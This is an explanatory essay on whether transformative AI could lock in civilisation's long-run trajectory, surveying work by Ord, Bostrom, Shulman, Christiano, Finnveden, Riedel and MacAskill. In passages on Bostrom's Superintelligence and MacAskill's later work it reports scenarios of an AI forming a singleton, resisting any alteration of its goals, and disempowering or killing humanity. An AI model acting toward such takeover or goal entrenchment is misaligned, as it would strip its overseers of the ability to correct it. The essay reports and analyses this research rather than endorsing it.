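# Why transformative AI may make it possible to change the long-run course of civilisation

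## What is a trajectory change, and when is it locked in?

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion more. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that descendants who reached other stars could last at least a thousand times longer than that. Some philosophers and AI researchers ask whether anything people do now could cause a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good civilisation's future is, rather than how long it lasts, given that civilisation survives.

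The effects of an action on civilisation may fade because people die, governments fall, and each generation revises the values it inherits. Advanced AI might remove those causes of change. If machines could do all the work of running and defending an institution, the institution might keep the same goals for millions of years, and the people who set those goals would have a more lasting influence than any earlier founder or conqueror.

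### Trajectories

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nicholas Beckstead (2013) defines a trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds. He pictures it as a set of graphs over time, each tracking one large variable such as wealth, technology, happiness or the state of science. He distinguishes three kinds of benefit. Curing a child's blindness has a proximate benefit for the child and the family. It may also speed up development, because the child becomes a more productive adult and the economy reaches each stage slightly sooner. The third kind, a trajectory change, alters which stages the world reaches at all. Edison's light bulb sped up development, since somebody else would have invented it later. Beckstead treats the US Constitution as a trajectory change because a particular group of men could easily have written a different document,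 and the one they wrote is now hard to amend.

Ord gives the idea a form that allows calculation. Let v(t) be the value of civilisation at time t, and let τ be the time at which civilisation ends. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = τ

The total value of the future equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. Preventing an early extinction increases the number of years, while a trajectory change alters the average. Suppose, for illustration, that a surviving civilisation would produce 100 units of value and faces a 10% risk of extinction, for an expected total of 90. Cutting the risk to 9% adds one unit, and making the surviving future 1% better at the original risk adds 0.9. Both gains grow in proportion to the size of the future, so a small, lasting improvement could be comparable in value to a small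 reduction in extinction risk. This calculation assumes that value adds up across time, which some ethical views reject, such as the view that what counts is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

The line between trajectory change and preventing extinction is less clear than the arithmetic implies. Beckstead counts averting extinction as an extreme trajectory change. The narrower sense, which assumes survival, suits the AI argument better because it isolates the disputed claim that people can affect the quality of a future that happens anyway. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) classes an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. And the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points out that human extinction might not leave the Earth, or this part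 of the universe, empty. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region at around 50%. Those figures are guesses, but if replacement is at all likely, the case for preventing extinction also rests partly on the judgement that human civilisation would be better than its replacement.

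### The objection that effects wash out

In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (2021), Duncan Webb states the objection as a trade-off. The stakes of an action may grow as we look further ahead, but our ability to predict its effects declines. If it declines quickly enough, the near-term consequences determine what we should do.

There is some evidence that the effects of large shocks fade. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad cites studies of Japanese and Vietnamese cities bombed in wartime, which found no detectable effect on population size, poverty rates or consumption half a century later. This is stronger evidence about economic recovery than about laws or beliefs, which need not return to their old state the way a city's population does.

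Arithmetic gives stronger reason than the historical evidence to doubt that an effect will last for very long periods. An effect with a 99% chance of surviving any given century has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and around a 2 in 10^44 chance of lasting a million years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its chance of failure would have to be below about one in 14,000 per century. No human institution has a record that would support such a figure.

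Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, a critic of the view that very distant effects should guide present choices, offers three versions of the objection:

- If the universe lasts forever, every action may have infinitely many good and bad effects, and comparisons of expected value break down.
- Nobody can justifiably say which present actions would have good effects in a billion years. To show how cheap such stories are, he builds one in favour of nuclear war. Suppose a war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He doesn't endorse the conclusion; he thinks that longtermists' preferred stories are no better supported.
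- Even a justified guess would carry negligible weight, because the probabilities compound over time.

The AI argument mainly addresses the compounding in this objection. Effects fade for particular reasons, and if AI removed those reasons, the chance of failure per century might drop close to zero. Ord explains that extinction escapes the objection because it could happen in our own time, it rules out recovery, and people can act to prevent it. Defenders of the AI argument claim in effect that some conditions of a surviving civilisation could share those features. Schwitzgebel's point about ignorance would still stand, since nobody may be able to foresee the value of a permanent effect.

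### What kind of AI the argument assumes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most detailed statement of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats any individual person at all tasks, in both quality and cost. This is a fairly modest assumption about capability by the standards of the field, because it doesn't require intelligence far beyond the human level. It matters that the definition covers all tasks, because an institution that can replace every soldier, engineer and administrator no longer depends on people who might change their minds.

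Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term describes consequences, so a collection of narrower systems could qualify by transforming the economy, even if none of them could do everything a person can, as artificial general intelligence (AGI) could. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI that is well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability. They also warn that stable institutions might not become possible as soon as AGI arrives, since developers might need more time to build systems with the right characteristics.

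### Three accounts of lock-in

Writers on the subject call a feature of the world "locked in" when it will stay as it is, or develop only within narrow limits, for a very long time. They disagree about what makes that true.

In *The Precipice*, as quoted in *AGI and Lock-in*, Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". On this account, the test is whether anyone is able to change them.

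Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of probability. A feature is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial chance. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still cannot predict the weather. Extinction counts as lock-in on this definition, as would the departure of many independent groups into space if that made global coordination permanently impossible. They worry most about value lock-in, where many different values might have ended up guiding powerful actors, but after some point all such actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

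MacAskill considers that the best definition available, but he prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. This requires effects that could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, that last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future.

To see how the accounts differ, imagine a woman who rules the whole world. Her rule is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Medicine has stopped her ageing, and her army, police and civil service consist of AI systems that obey her. She could rewrite the constitution tomorrow and nobody could stop her, but she likes it as it is and still will in a million years.

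Under Ord's wording, it is unclear whether her constitution is locked in. She can easily change it but her subjects can't, so the answer depends on whose abilities count. Counting only the subjects' abilities doesn't fix the definition, because a constitution that the ruler rewrote every year would then also count as locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the wording for this reason, and add that it is especially unclear who has which options when some of the beings involved were designed to dislike certain changes. MacAskill similarly objects that rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases the concept should capture.

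Under the probabilistic definition, the constitution is locked in if the imagined observer has seen many rulers like her and almost none of them ever changed it, even if she is free to change it. The definition also makes it possible to date lock-in, which might have happened when she took power, or years later, when she altered her own brain to make her preferences permanent.

The case also meets MacAskill's conditions if a rival could easily have won and her constitution makes the future predictably better or worse. The two accounts differ in other cases. Suppose she steps down after a century and lets her subjects settle everything by open debate, but the schools she founded have permanently lowered the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 40%. Every outcome remains possible and uncertainty has hardly fallen, so there is little lock-in, but there is lasting path-dependence. Or suppose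 she fixes her constitution forever, but nobody can estimate whether it is better or worse than the likely alternatives. That is lock-in without the predictable effect on value that MacAskill requires.

The probabilistic definition is suited to asking whether an institution could last a million years, but asking whether it is worth trying to affect the outcome also requires MacAskill's third condition. Neither account marks a sharp boundary, since "notable" uncertainty and a "meaningful" fraction are matters of degree. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition also puts a rash decision to impose one person's current opinions in the same category as the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains willing to reconsider.

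### Five pictures of the future

*AGI and Lock-in* opens with five claims about what will happen to intelligent life over the next millions or trillions of years.

- Extinction: humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- Evolution: life will spread through the stars, and Darwinian competition will push it towards whatever reproduces best.
- Moral convergence: reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
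- Permanent unpredictability: at no point will anyone be able to foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- Contingent stability: many features of society could be made stable for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, so that the long run depends on what happens early.

The argument needs contingent stability, meaning that the future becomes predictable and that its course depends on the starting point. On the evolutionary picture, or if moral reflection always ends in the same place, the future is quite predictable but doesn't depend on the starting point, so early actors can't influence where it ends up. If the future stays unpredictable forever, today's choices may change it enormously, but no one can steer it, which is close to the washing-out objection.

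Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think permanent unpredictability is unlikely. They are more cautious about the other alternatives, saying one could reasonably argue that extinction, evolution or convergence is the probable end point even if stable institutions are possible.

### Four separate questions

Much of the confusion about lock-in comes from treating questions with different answers as one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman try to answer only one of these questions at length, which is whether lock-in is feasible given AGI and people determined to bring it about. They are most confident that it is feasible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since such a civilisation could stagnate without serious harm. For a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think lock-in is more likely than not to be feasible, and that this deserves at least a 20% probability.

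How likely lock-in is depends on what people want, how much lock-in costs and who holds power. MacAskill goes further and expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. This is his personal estimate, and the case that lock-in is feasible doesn't depend on it.

Whether lock-in is desirable depends on what is locked in. Permanent rule by bad values would be a catastrophe, but permanently guaranteeing basic human rights might require some of the same mechanisms. Whether lock-in is likely is a separate question, so someone could consistently believe that it is likely and would be terrible, or that it would be good but will never happen.

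The remaining question is whether anyone can influence the outcome now. The answer could be no even if the answers to the other three are yes. If lock-in is two centuries away, the effects of an action taken today have to last through two centuries of ordinary history before anything preserves them, and the washing-out objection applies in full during that time.

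## Where did the argument come from?

In November 1998 Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, wrote to an internet mailing list that people should think about what happens after machines overtake human intelligence, because several futures might be possible and human choices before that point might decide which one came about (Bostrom 1998). Almost a quarter of a century passed before anyone explained at length why the effects of those choices should be expected to last. Over that time, writers on the subject stopped assuming that a single world power was needed to preserve those effects, and stopped relying on machines far more intelligent than people. They also came to treat lock-in as a reason to act, whereas earlier writers had mostly treated it as a danger.

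In a post that September, Bostrom had defined a "singleton" as a power with no outside competitors, constrained only by the laws of nature and its own standards. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent one would form fairly soon. He said that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that the thesis did not specify its goals, which might include leaving everyone free to pursue their own. Another member of the list, Peter McCluskey, proposed calling such a singleton a "noncoercive world government" and thought the phrase sounded odd for good reason. Bostrom answered that if people existed as software, for example, the singleton could arrange their world so that nobody was physically able to injure or rob anybody else.

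### One agency at the top

Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), published in a philosophy journal the following year, gave the idea of a singleton its standard form. It defines one as a world order with a single agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

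A world government would often fit this definition, but not if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach of the Earth, because it would still have rivals. A singleton could also look nothing like a state. For example, a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. If all advanced cultures came to share the same values, Bostrom would count the cultures together as the agency. He also allowed for a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that outsiders find it in their interest to join until everyone has. All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but together they produce a result that none of them wants.

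He wanted a good singleton because of that ability. Such a singleton could stop arms races, as well as a race to colonise space in which competitors burned up the resources they were competing for. It could also distribute the benefits of a new technology before one group used its lead in that technology against everyone else.

The main danger Bostrom saw was that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a country is badly run today, rivals overtake or invade it, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and the example of more successful neighbours encourages reformers. A bad singleton would face none of this outside pressure, although Bostrom thought a good one might maintain a variety of societies within itself as insurance. He also worried that a singleton would add layers of bureaucracy, and that somebody might try to create one by force while opponents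 could still fight back. He added that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom considered it "more likely true than not". He pointed to the growth of social organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This is fairly weak evidence, since many large empires have also broken up and the number of independent countries rose steeply in the twentieth century. More specifically, he suggested that one agency might gain a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and stop others from catching up, or that a disaster might build support for a singleton, much as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He expected some technologies, such as reliable lie detection, to help a singleton form, and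 thought that cryptography might hinder a centralised one.

The hypothesis is easier to accept than it sounds because the definition is so broad. For example, someone who expects all thoughtful beings to eventually agree about ethics can believe it without expecting anyone to rule the world.

Permanence was part of Bostrom's thesis in 1998, but by 2005 he had become more cautious about it. He raises it only at the end of the 2005 note, saying that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He didn't discuss whether the singleton's own goals would stay the same.

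*The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), considers the worst case, a totalitarian regime that lasts. It is a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. In a 2005 preview on Econlib, Caplan wrote that the best thing one could say about the main totalitarian regimes was that they hadn't lasted long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao's death. Caplan asked whether a future regime might last longer. He was especially worried about world government, because its subjects would have no freer and richer countries to compare with their own.

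Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. When he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008), he warned that turning to world government to deal with other global risks could help bring about a greater one. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who recommended the chapter, guessed that even if a world government already existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%. He still thought the outcome was bad enough for a small risk to matter.

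Both numbers are guesses, as Caplan and Somin said, and a thousand years is short compared with the millions that later writers discuss. Caplan's study of a kind of regime that had actually existed was more useful, because its weaknesses were known and one could ask which of them new technology might remove.

### Ordinary minds in large numbers

A dictator's most obvious weakness is that he depends on other people. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described how a regime might escape that dependence by using emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. Emulations would be easy to copy, and some might belong to what Shulman called a superorganism, a group of related copies who are each willing to die for the group's aims. A government could choose one loyal mind, test it exhaustively, and fill its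 army, bureaucracy and police force with billions of copies. It could then replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed its views.

Shulman concluded that a singleton would be easier to form than people had assumed, and that this was both good and bad. The same police force could ban weapons of mass destruction, enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", a risk he cited Caplan on. It could also restrain competition between emulations, which might otherwise push them to make risky changes to their own minds until little that humans value was left.

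He described both a violent and a peaceful route to world order. In the violent one, a state could destroy its enemy with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own population. People who care about their own survival would find that terrible, but a superorganism could treat the deaths much like the routine deletion of copies. In the peaceful one, two states that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. If more states joined, the arrangement could grow into a singleton without anyone conquering the world.

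Shulman's argument doesn't require a mind cleverer than the cleverest humans. His emulations are powerful because they are cheap, numerous and alike. In an Oxford talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he applied the same reasoning to intelligent software in general. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a response on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treated Shulman's paper as a supplement to a better-known argument, in which an artificial mind improves from stupid to extremely clever so quickly that it ends up ruling the world alone.

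Bostrom gave that argument its fullest treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary, gives his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in almost every domain of interest. Bostrom argued that the first such system might gain a large enough advantage over everyone else to form a singleton, and would then have strong reasons to stop anyone from altering its goals. This gave a reason, missing in 2005, why a singleton would keep the same goals. It also meant that the long-run future might depend on whether the system's designers had solved the technical problem of giving it the goals they intended. But readers who doubted that one system could get so far ahead had little reason to accept the conclusion.

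In the same year, Paul Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) described how influence could persist without a world ruler or a superintelligence. In a very simple economy, people who invest everything they have keep the same share of the world's resources forever. Christiano argued that the real world differs largely because its most important resource is people, and nobody can control what the next generation wants. If machines did all the work and served their owners' values, the simple model might become roughly true. A group that held 1% of the world's resources shortly after the arrival of human-level AI could then expect to hold about 1% for a very long time. Christiano called this plausible but far from certain.

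In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman date to 2020, Brian Tomasik replied that the actual shares would still change, because some investments fail, wars destroy wealth unevenly, and coalitions take resources from groups they dislike. Christiano had already accepted the first part of this, saying that shares would be constant only in expectation. Constancy in expectation is enough for estimating the average effect of gaining influence now.

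Tomasik's second and more serious objection is that values themselves may mutate, in which case having more power today doesn't predict how much power the same values will have later. He agreed that agents would have strong reasons to protect their goals, but leaned towards thinking that this would be hard. In a complex system the goals may be spread through many interacting parts, and a computer's goals are easier to edit than a human's, so AGI might speed up changes in values. He also pointed out that a civilisation might lock in its goals only after they had changed so much that present-day humans would find them almost completely alien.

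### A weak point in the case

By 2021 some writers relied heavily on the idea of lock-in, but nobody had published a thorough defence of it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had written a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. One of his reasons was that transformative AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In a follow-up, *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he called his discussion of that claim "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged that no in-depth technical report supported it.

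He had been relying on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who had worked on the question at Open Philanthropy. The July 2021 version of Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* sets out the case that a goal-directed AGI could permanently fix its own goals, along with the main questions on which that conclusion depends.

Karnofsky then considered the possibility that lock-in was impossible, and thought most of his case would still hold. AI that automated science could still produce a world in which humans were no longer the main force, and this century would still be the last chance to shape that transition. He was more worried that advanced AI might not change the world as quickly or as much as he had argued.

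This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the transition matters, but it doesn't answer the washing-out objection. People could shape the transition and still have no predictable effect on life a million years later. Karnofsky's claim about the distant future was weaker. He called it a serious possibility and said he was "far from confident in the thinking here". Hanson had objected on his blog that competition between societies would continue, and Karnofsky agreed that technology seemed less likely to remove this source of change than others, such as ageing. He replied that power might become concentrated or that space settlements might be easy to defend. Even if competition continued, its results might be predictable, so this century could still matter by deciding between three broad kinds of future.

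The first version of *AGI and Lock-in* came out in 2022. It grew out of an unfinished report that Riedel had begun at Open Philanthropy. Lukas Finnveden did most of the work while at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom had written his 2005 note, and Shulman contributed many of the ideas. The paper provided the long technical argument that Karnofsky's series had lacked, about how an institution could store its goals, act on them and defend itself.

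Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assumed only roughly human-level AI, partly because they thought it easier to reason about than superintelligence. Rejecting Bostrom's picture of one machine rapidly surpassing the rest of the world is therefore not enough to reject their argument. Their argument still depends on AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals, which they acknowledged nobody yet knew how to build.

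They kept part of Bostrom's picture. Their strongest claims concern an institution that, like a singleton, already has uncontested military and economic dominance. But they presented this as one set of circumstances in which stability is feasible, and thought the world's values might also stabilise without such an institution.

### From a danger to a reason to act

Permanent stability had always had some appeal. Bostrom wanted a good singleton to solve coordination problems, and Shulman saw that copied minds could protect a liberal constitution. But Caplan wrote about a lasting world order as a catastrophe, and Karnofsky called lock-in "a scary possibility by default".

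MacAskill brought the subject to a wider public in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a passage he later quoted in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he lists rulers who tried to entrench one set of values by force. Pope Innocent III, for example, launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Cases like this are good evidence that some powerful people will use the means of lock-in if they get them, but weaker evidence that they succeed. The Church eliminated the Cathars but lost much of Europe to Protestantism two centuries later.

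Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025) made the argument much less dependent on a world ruler. AI could enforce a constitution inside one country, which would matter in the long run if that country kept a stable share of global power. It could also enforce a treaty between two countries. People might live indefinitely, design their successors to share their values, or alter their own minds so that they could never change their beliefs. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, the first settlers might keep them forever, even if nobody had intended to lock in the future.

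The longer list of routes makes it more likely that something will last, since the argument no longer depends on any one of them. It also makes it harder to decide what to do, because a policy that prevents a world dictatorship might do nothing to make the division of star systems fair.

MacAskill also used the argument against people who think that preventing extinction is the only way to affect the distant future. Many of them want to stop AI from taking over, but an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Stopping it would therefore change the quality of the future, and anyone who thinks that worthwhile must judge that a future under human control would be better. MacAskill doesn't see why someone could make that judgement but have no view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better in the long run.

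One answer is that human futures resemble each other much more than they resemble AI futures. MacAskill acknowledges this possibility but thinks human futures also vary greatly in value. A thorough sceptic could instead accept the comparison and conclude that nobody knows whether preventing an AI takeover would improve the distant future either.

The possibility of lock-in gives people a reason to act only if there is something useful they can do in time. In a summary of his Forethought paper *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI drives extremely rapid progress in AI itself, will begin within ten years at over one in three. But in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he wrote that the case for this work ultimately depends on the concrete actions available, and that the ones he proposed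 weren't "deeply vetted".

In January 2026, MacAskill and Guive Assadi used the argument to criticise maxipok, a rule Bostrom had proposed. Maxipok tells people who want to help humanity to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. One defence of the rule is that the effects of doing anything else will fade over time. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi reply that values, institutions and distributions of resources might all become locked in this century. If distributions of resources were locked in, a group's initial share of wealth could matter in the long run, as Christiano had suggested in 2014. Work on the question of a single world power has also continued, and five days later Forethought published a paper by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar on AGI and world government.

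Some people who work on lock-in still use the word mainly for something bad. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, which studies lock-in, traces the idea to Bostrom in 2005 and MacAskill in 2025. It defines lock-in as some feature of the world, typically a negative element of human culture, becoming stable for centuries or longer. A repressive state that lasted 500 years would meet that definition, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have millions of years in mind when they write about value lock-in.

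## What has stopped people from fixing the future until now, and what would AI change?

Many emperors and dictators wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever, and so far none has succeeded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this is weak evidence about the future, because AI could remove much of what brought earlier regimes down. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. The comparison works only if something will eventually slow the pace of change, so it matters what has kept societies changing and whether AI would stop it.

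### Causes of change

AI bears much more directly on some causes of change than on others.

| Cause of change | How AI might weaken it | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Death of leaders | Faster medical research ends ageing, or the leader is a digital mind | Strong for how long one person can live, weaker for how long one person can rule |
| Generational replacement | People stop dying, or choose the values of those who come next | Strong if developers learn to instil values reliably |
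| Rebellion | AI systems replace soldiers, police and officials | Strong if the systems stay loyal |
| Foreign intervention | One power uses a lead in AI to dominate the others | Weak, since AI could also sharpen rivalry |
| New technology | AI brings forward the day when nothing major is left to invent | Weak at first, because AI would speed up invention before ending it |
| Natural shocks | Better forecasts, back-up copies and energy that doesn't depend on the sun | Strong |

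Natural shocks are the easiest to deal with because, unlike rebels, they don't adapt to defences. Droughts, floods and epidemics have often upset the existing order, but MacAskill expects advanced technology to predict and manage almost all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a natural disaster big enough to threaten civilisation would do so mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and that well-prepared machines could survive until the dust cleared.

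New technology is a harder obstacle to deal with. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Inventions would stop upsetting societies at technological maturity, the point at which all major technologies exist, but nobody knows how far off that is. Until then, AGI would probably make things less stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves expect that it could speed up technical and political change so much that a single year would bring a lot of turmoil. They also argue that a coalition which already dominates the world, and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, wouldn't lose its position because an invention suited a weaker group's values. That may be right, but the coalition would be protected by its dominance, which it would first have to achieve during the turmoil.

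Foreign powers have ended regimes by conquest and by example. The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Isolation can delay this kind of influence. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was cut off from the world, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI would remove outside pressure only if one power came to dominate, or if territory became much easier to defend than to attack.

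Some coups and revolutions succeed because soldiers and police join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, only rebels strong enough to defeat all the security forces would have a chance.

Karnofsky adds two causes that have little to do with enemies: governments have never been able to monitor most of what happens in their own territory, and most elected governments want to improve their societies rather than preserve them. Technology could give governments far more control. It could also leave them less to improve, and they might then decide to keep things as they are. The last idea is a guess about what people will want, and they may never agree that nothing is left to improve.

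### Does it matter when a ruler dies?

Caplan held that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In his Econlib preview, he argued that a totalitarian state can outlast its founder only if the next leaders are as committed as he was. But while freer countries exist, the state has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see demoralises them. Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technologies were those that would help with succession. Extending the leader's life is an obvious example. Another is better lie detection, which, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime could use to keep anyone who doesn't truly believe in its ideology out of office.

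Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, reached a different conclusion by looking at a large number of rulers. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, he described taking political scientists' databases of leaders and fitting a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimated how factors such as age changed a leader's risk of losing power over time. When he removed the effect of ageing, authoritarian leaders ruled for an average of only four years longer than their usual 12 or so. New dictators run a high risk of losing power because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the ambitious people around them. *AGI and Lock-in*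 cites his result but notes that the full analysis was still forthcoming.

The average gain of four years is a poor guide to how much longer the most secure dictators would rule if they were immortal. Caplan told the same podcast that if Stalin had made himself immortal, there was an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia. A ruler with a constant yearly risk of removal and an expected 16 years in power would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting from Stalin's death in 1953 until the interview in 2018. Stalin's risk was surely much lower, since he had already ruled for about a quarter of a century and had killed many of the people who might have replaced him. A researcher told the Russian news outlet Meduza (2023) that once personalist leaders, who hold power themselves instead of sharing it with a party or an army, have ruled for 20 years, they most often leave power by dying in office.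 Ending ageing could therefore let such rulers stay in power much longer. But even Caplan's estimate doesn't imply permanent rule. If Stalin's yearly risk stayed at the level that 80% over 65 years implies, he would have about a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Sandberg's figure also comes from a world in which everyone knows that the ruler will die. Rivals who are willing to wait for a ruler to die might turn to violence if he no longer aged, and then an end to ageing would add less than four years. But the people who overthrow dictators are mostly the people dictators depend on, and AI might also replace them.

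Dictatorships usually survive their leader's death. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after all other kinds of exit, including coups, civil wars and foreign intervention. Writing for Good Authority, they gave Uzbekistan as a typical case. When President Islam Karimov died in 2016, the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over, but someone else did and very little happened. Even personalist dictatorships, where a leader's death is most disruptive, survive it about 80% of the time, according to the researcher who spoke to Meduza.

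The difference between 87% and 43% is partly a matter of definition, since people who start a civil war usually want to replace the regime as well as its leader. A regime can also survive while its policies change. Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, though their rule became milder in both countries. Caplan was interested in that sort of change, as are writers on lock-in, who care more about whether values last than whether the same party holds office.

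Sudden deaths seem to matter more. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss*, examined assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, using the fact that whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck. On average, the assassination of an autocrat led to a sustained move towards democracy. The contrast may arise because rulers who die of old age usually leave time to arrange the succession, though countries where people try to kill the leader may also be unusual in other ways. But about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another, according to Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), who compiled data on the 280 autocratic regimes in existence between 1946 and 2010.

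The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, according to Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo. He credits democratic institutions with keeping turnover regular, and suggests that dictators may be getting older because of better medicine and better methods of holding on to power. Sandberg's remedy for long lives was term limits, perhaps with nobody allowed to hold the same job for more than a century. Such limits would work better in a university than in a dictatorship, where the ruler can abolish them.

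In democracies, the deaths of ordinary people may matter more than those of leaders, because each generation of voters brings different views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. Sandberg called the evidence for Planck's idea mixed, since some scientific revolutions won over established scientists. He also saw little sign that long life had made northern Europe stagnant. This offers little reassurance about a world without death, because northern Europeans still die and are replaced by younger generations.

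### Changing the people in charge

MacAskill describes several ways in which advanced technology might change the people who hold power, as well as their circumstances.

AI might let people stop ageing, either through medical research that keeps their bodies from wearing out or by running their minds as software. People who were powerful when this became possible could influence the distant future by still being alive then. They would also have more reason to hold on to power, since they could enjoy it for longer. Even a ruler who didn't care what happened after his death would have a selfish reason to care about the next ten thousand years.

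Software can also be copied exactly. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to closely imitate his personality. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Replacing ambitious colleagues with copies would remove the main danger in Sandberg's account, which a longer life alone would not do. It would also solve Caplan's problem, because no successor would arrive with doubts picked up abroad. MacAskill concludes that, without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

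Stalin is an odd choice, however. If he mainly wanted power for himself, then each copy would want power for itself, and the copy in charge of the secret police would be as skilled as the original at getting it. Shulman's superorganisms avoid this problem because their members put the group first. The copies would also start to differ once they had different jobs and experiences. Stalin trained for the priesthood before he became a revolutionary, so his mind could evidently change a great deal. A regime of copies would have to keep replacing them, as Shulman suggested, or keep checking them against the original.

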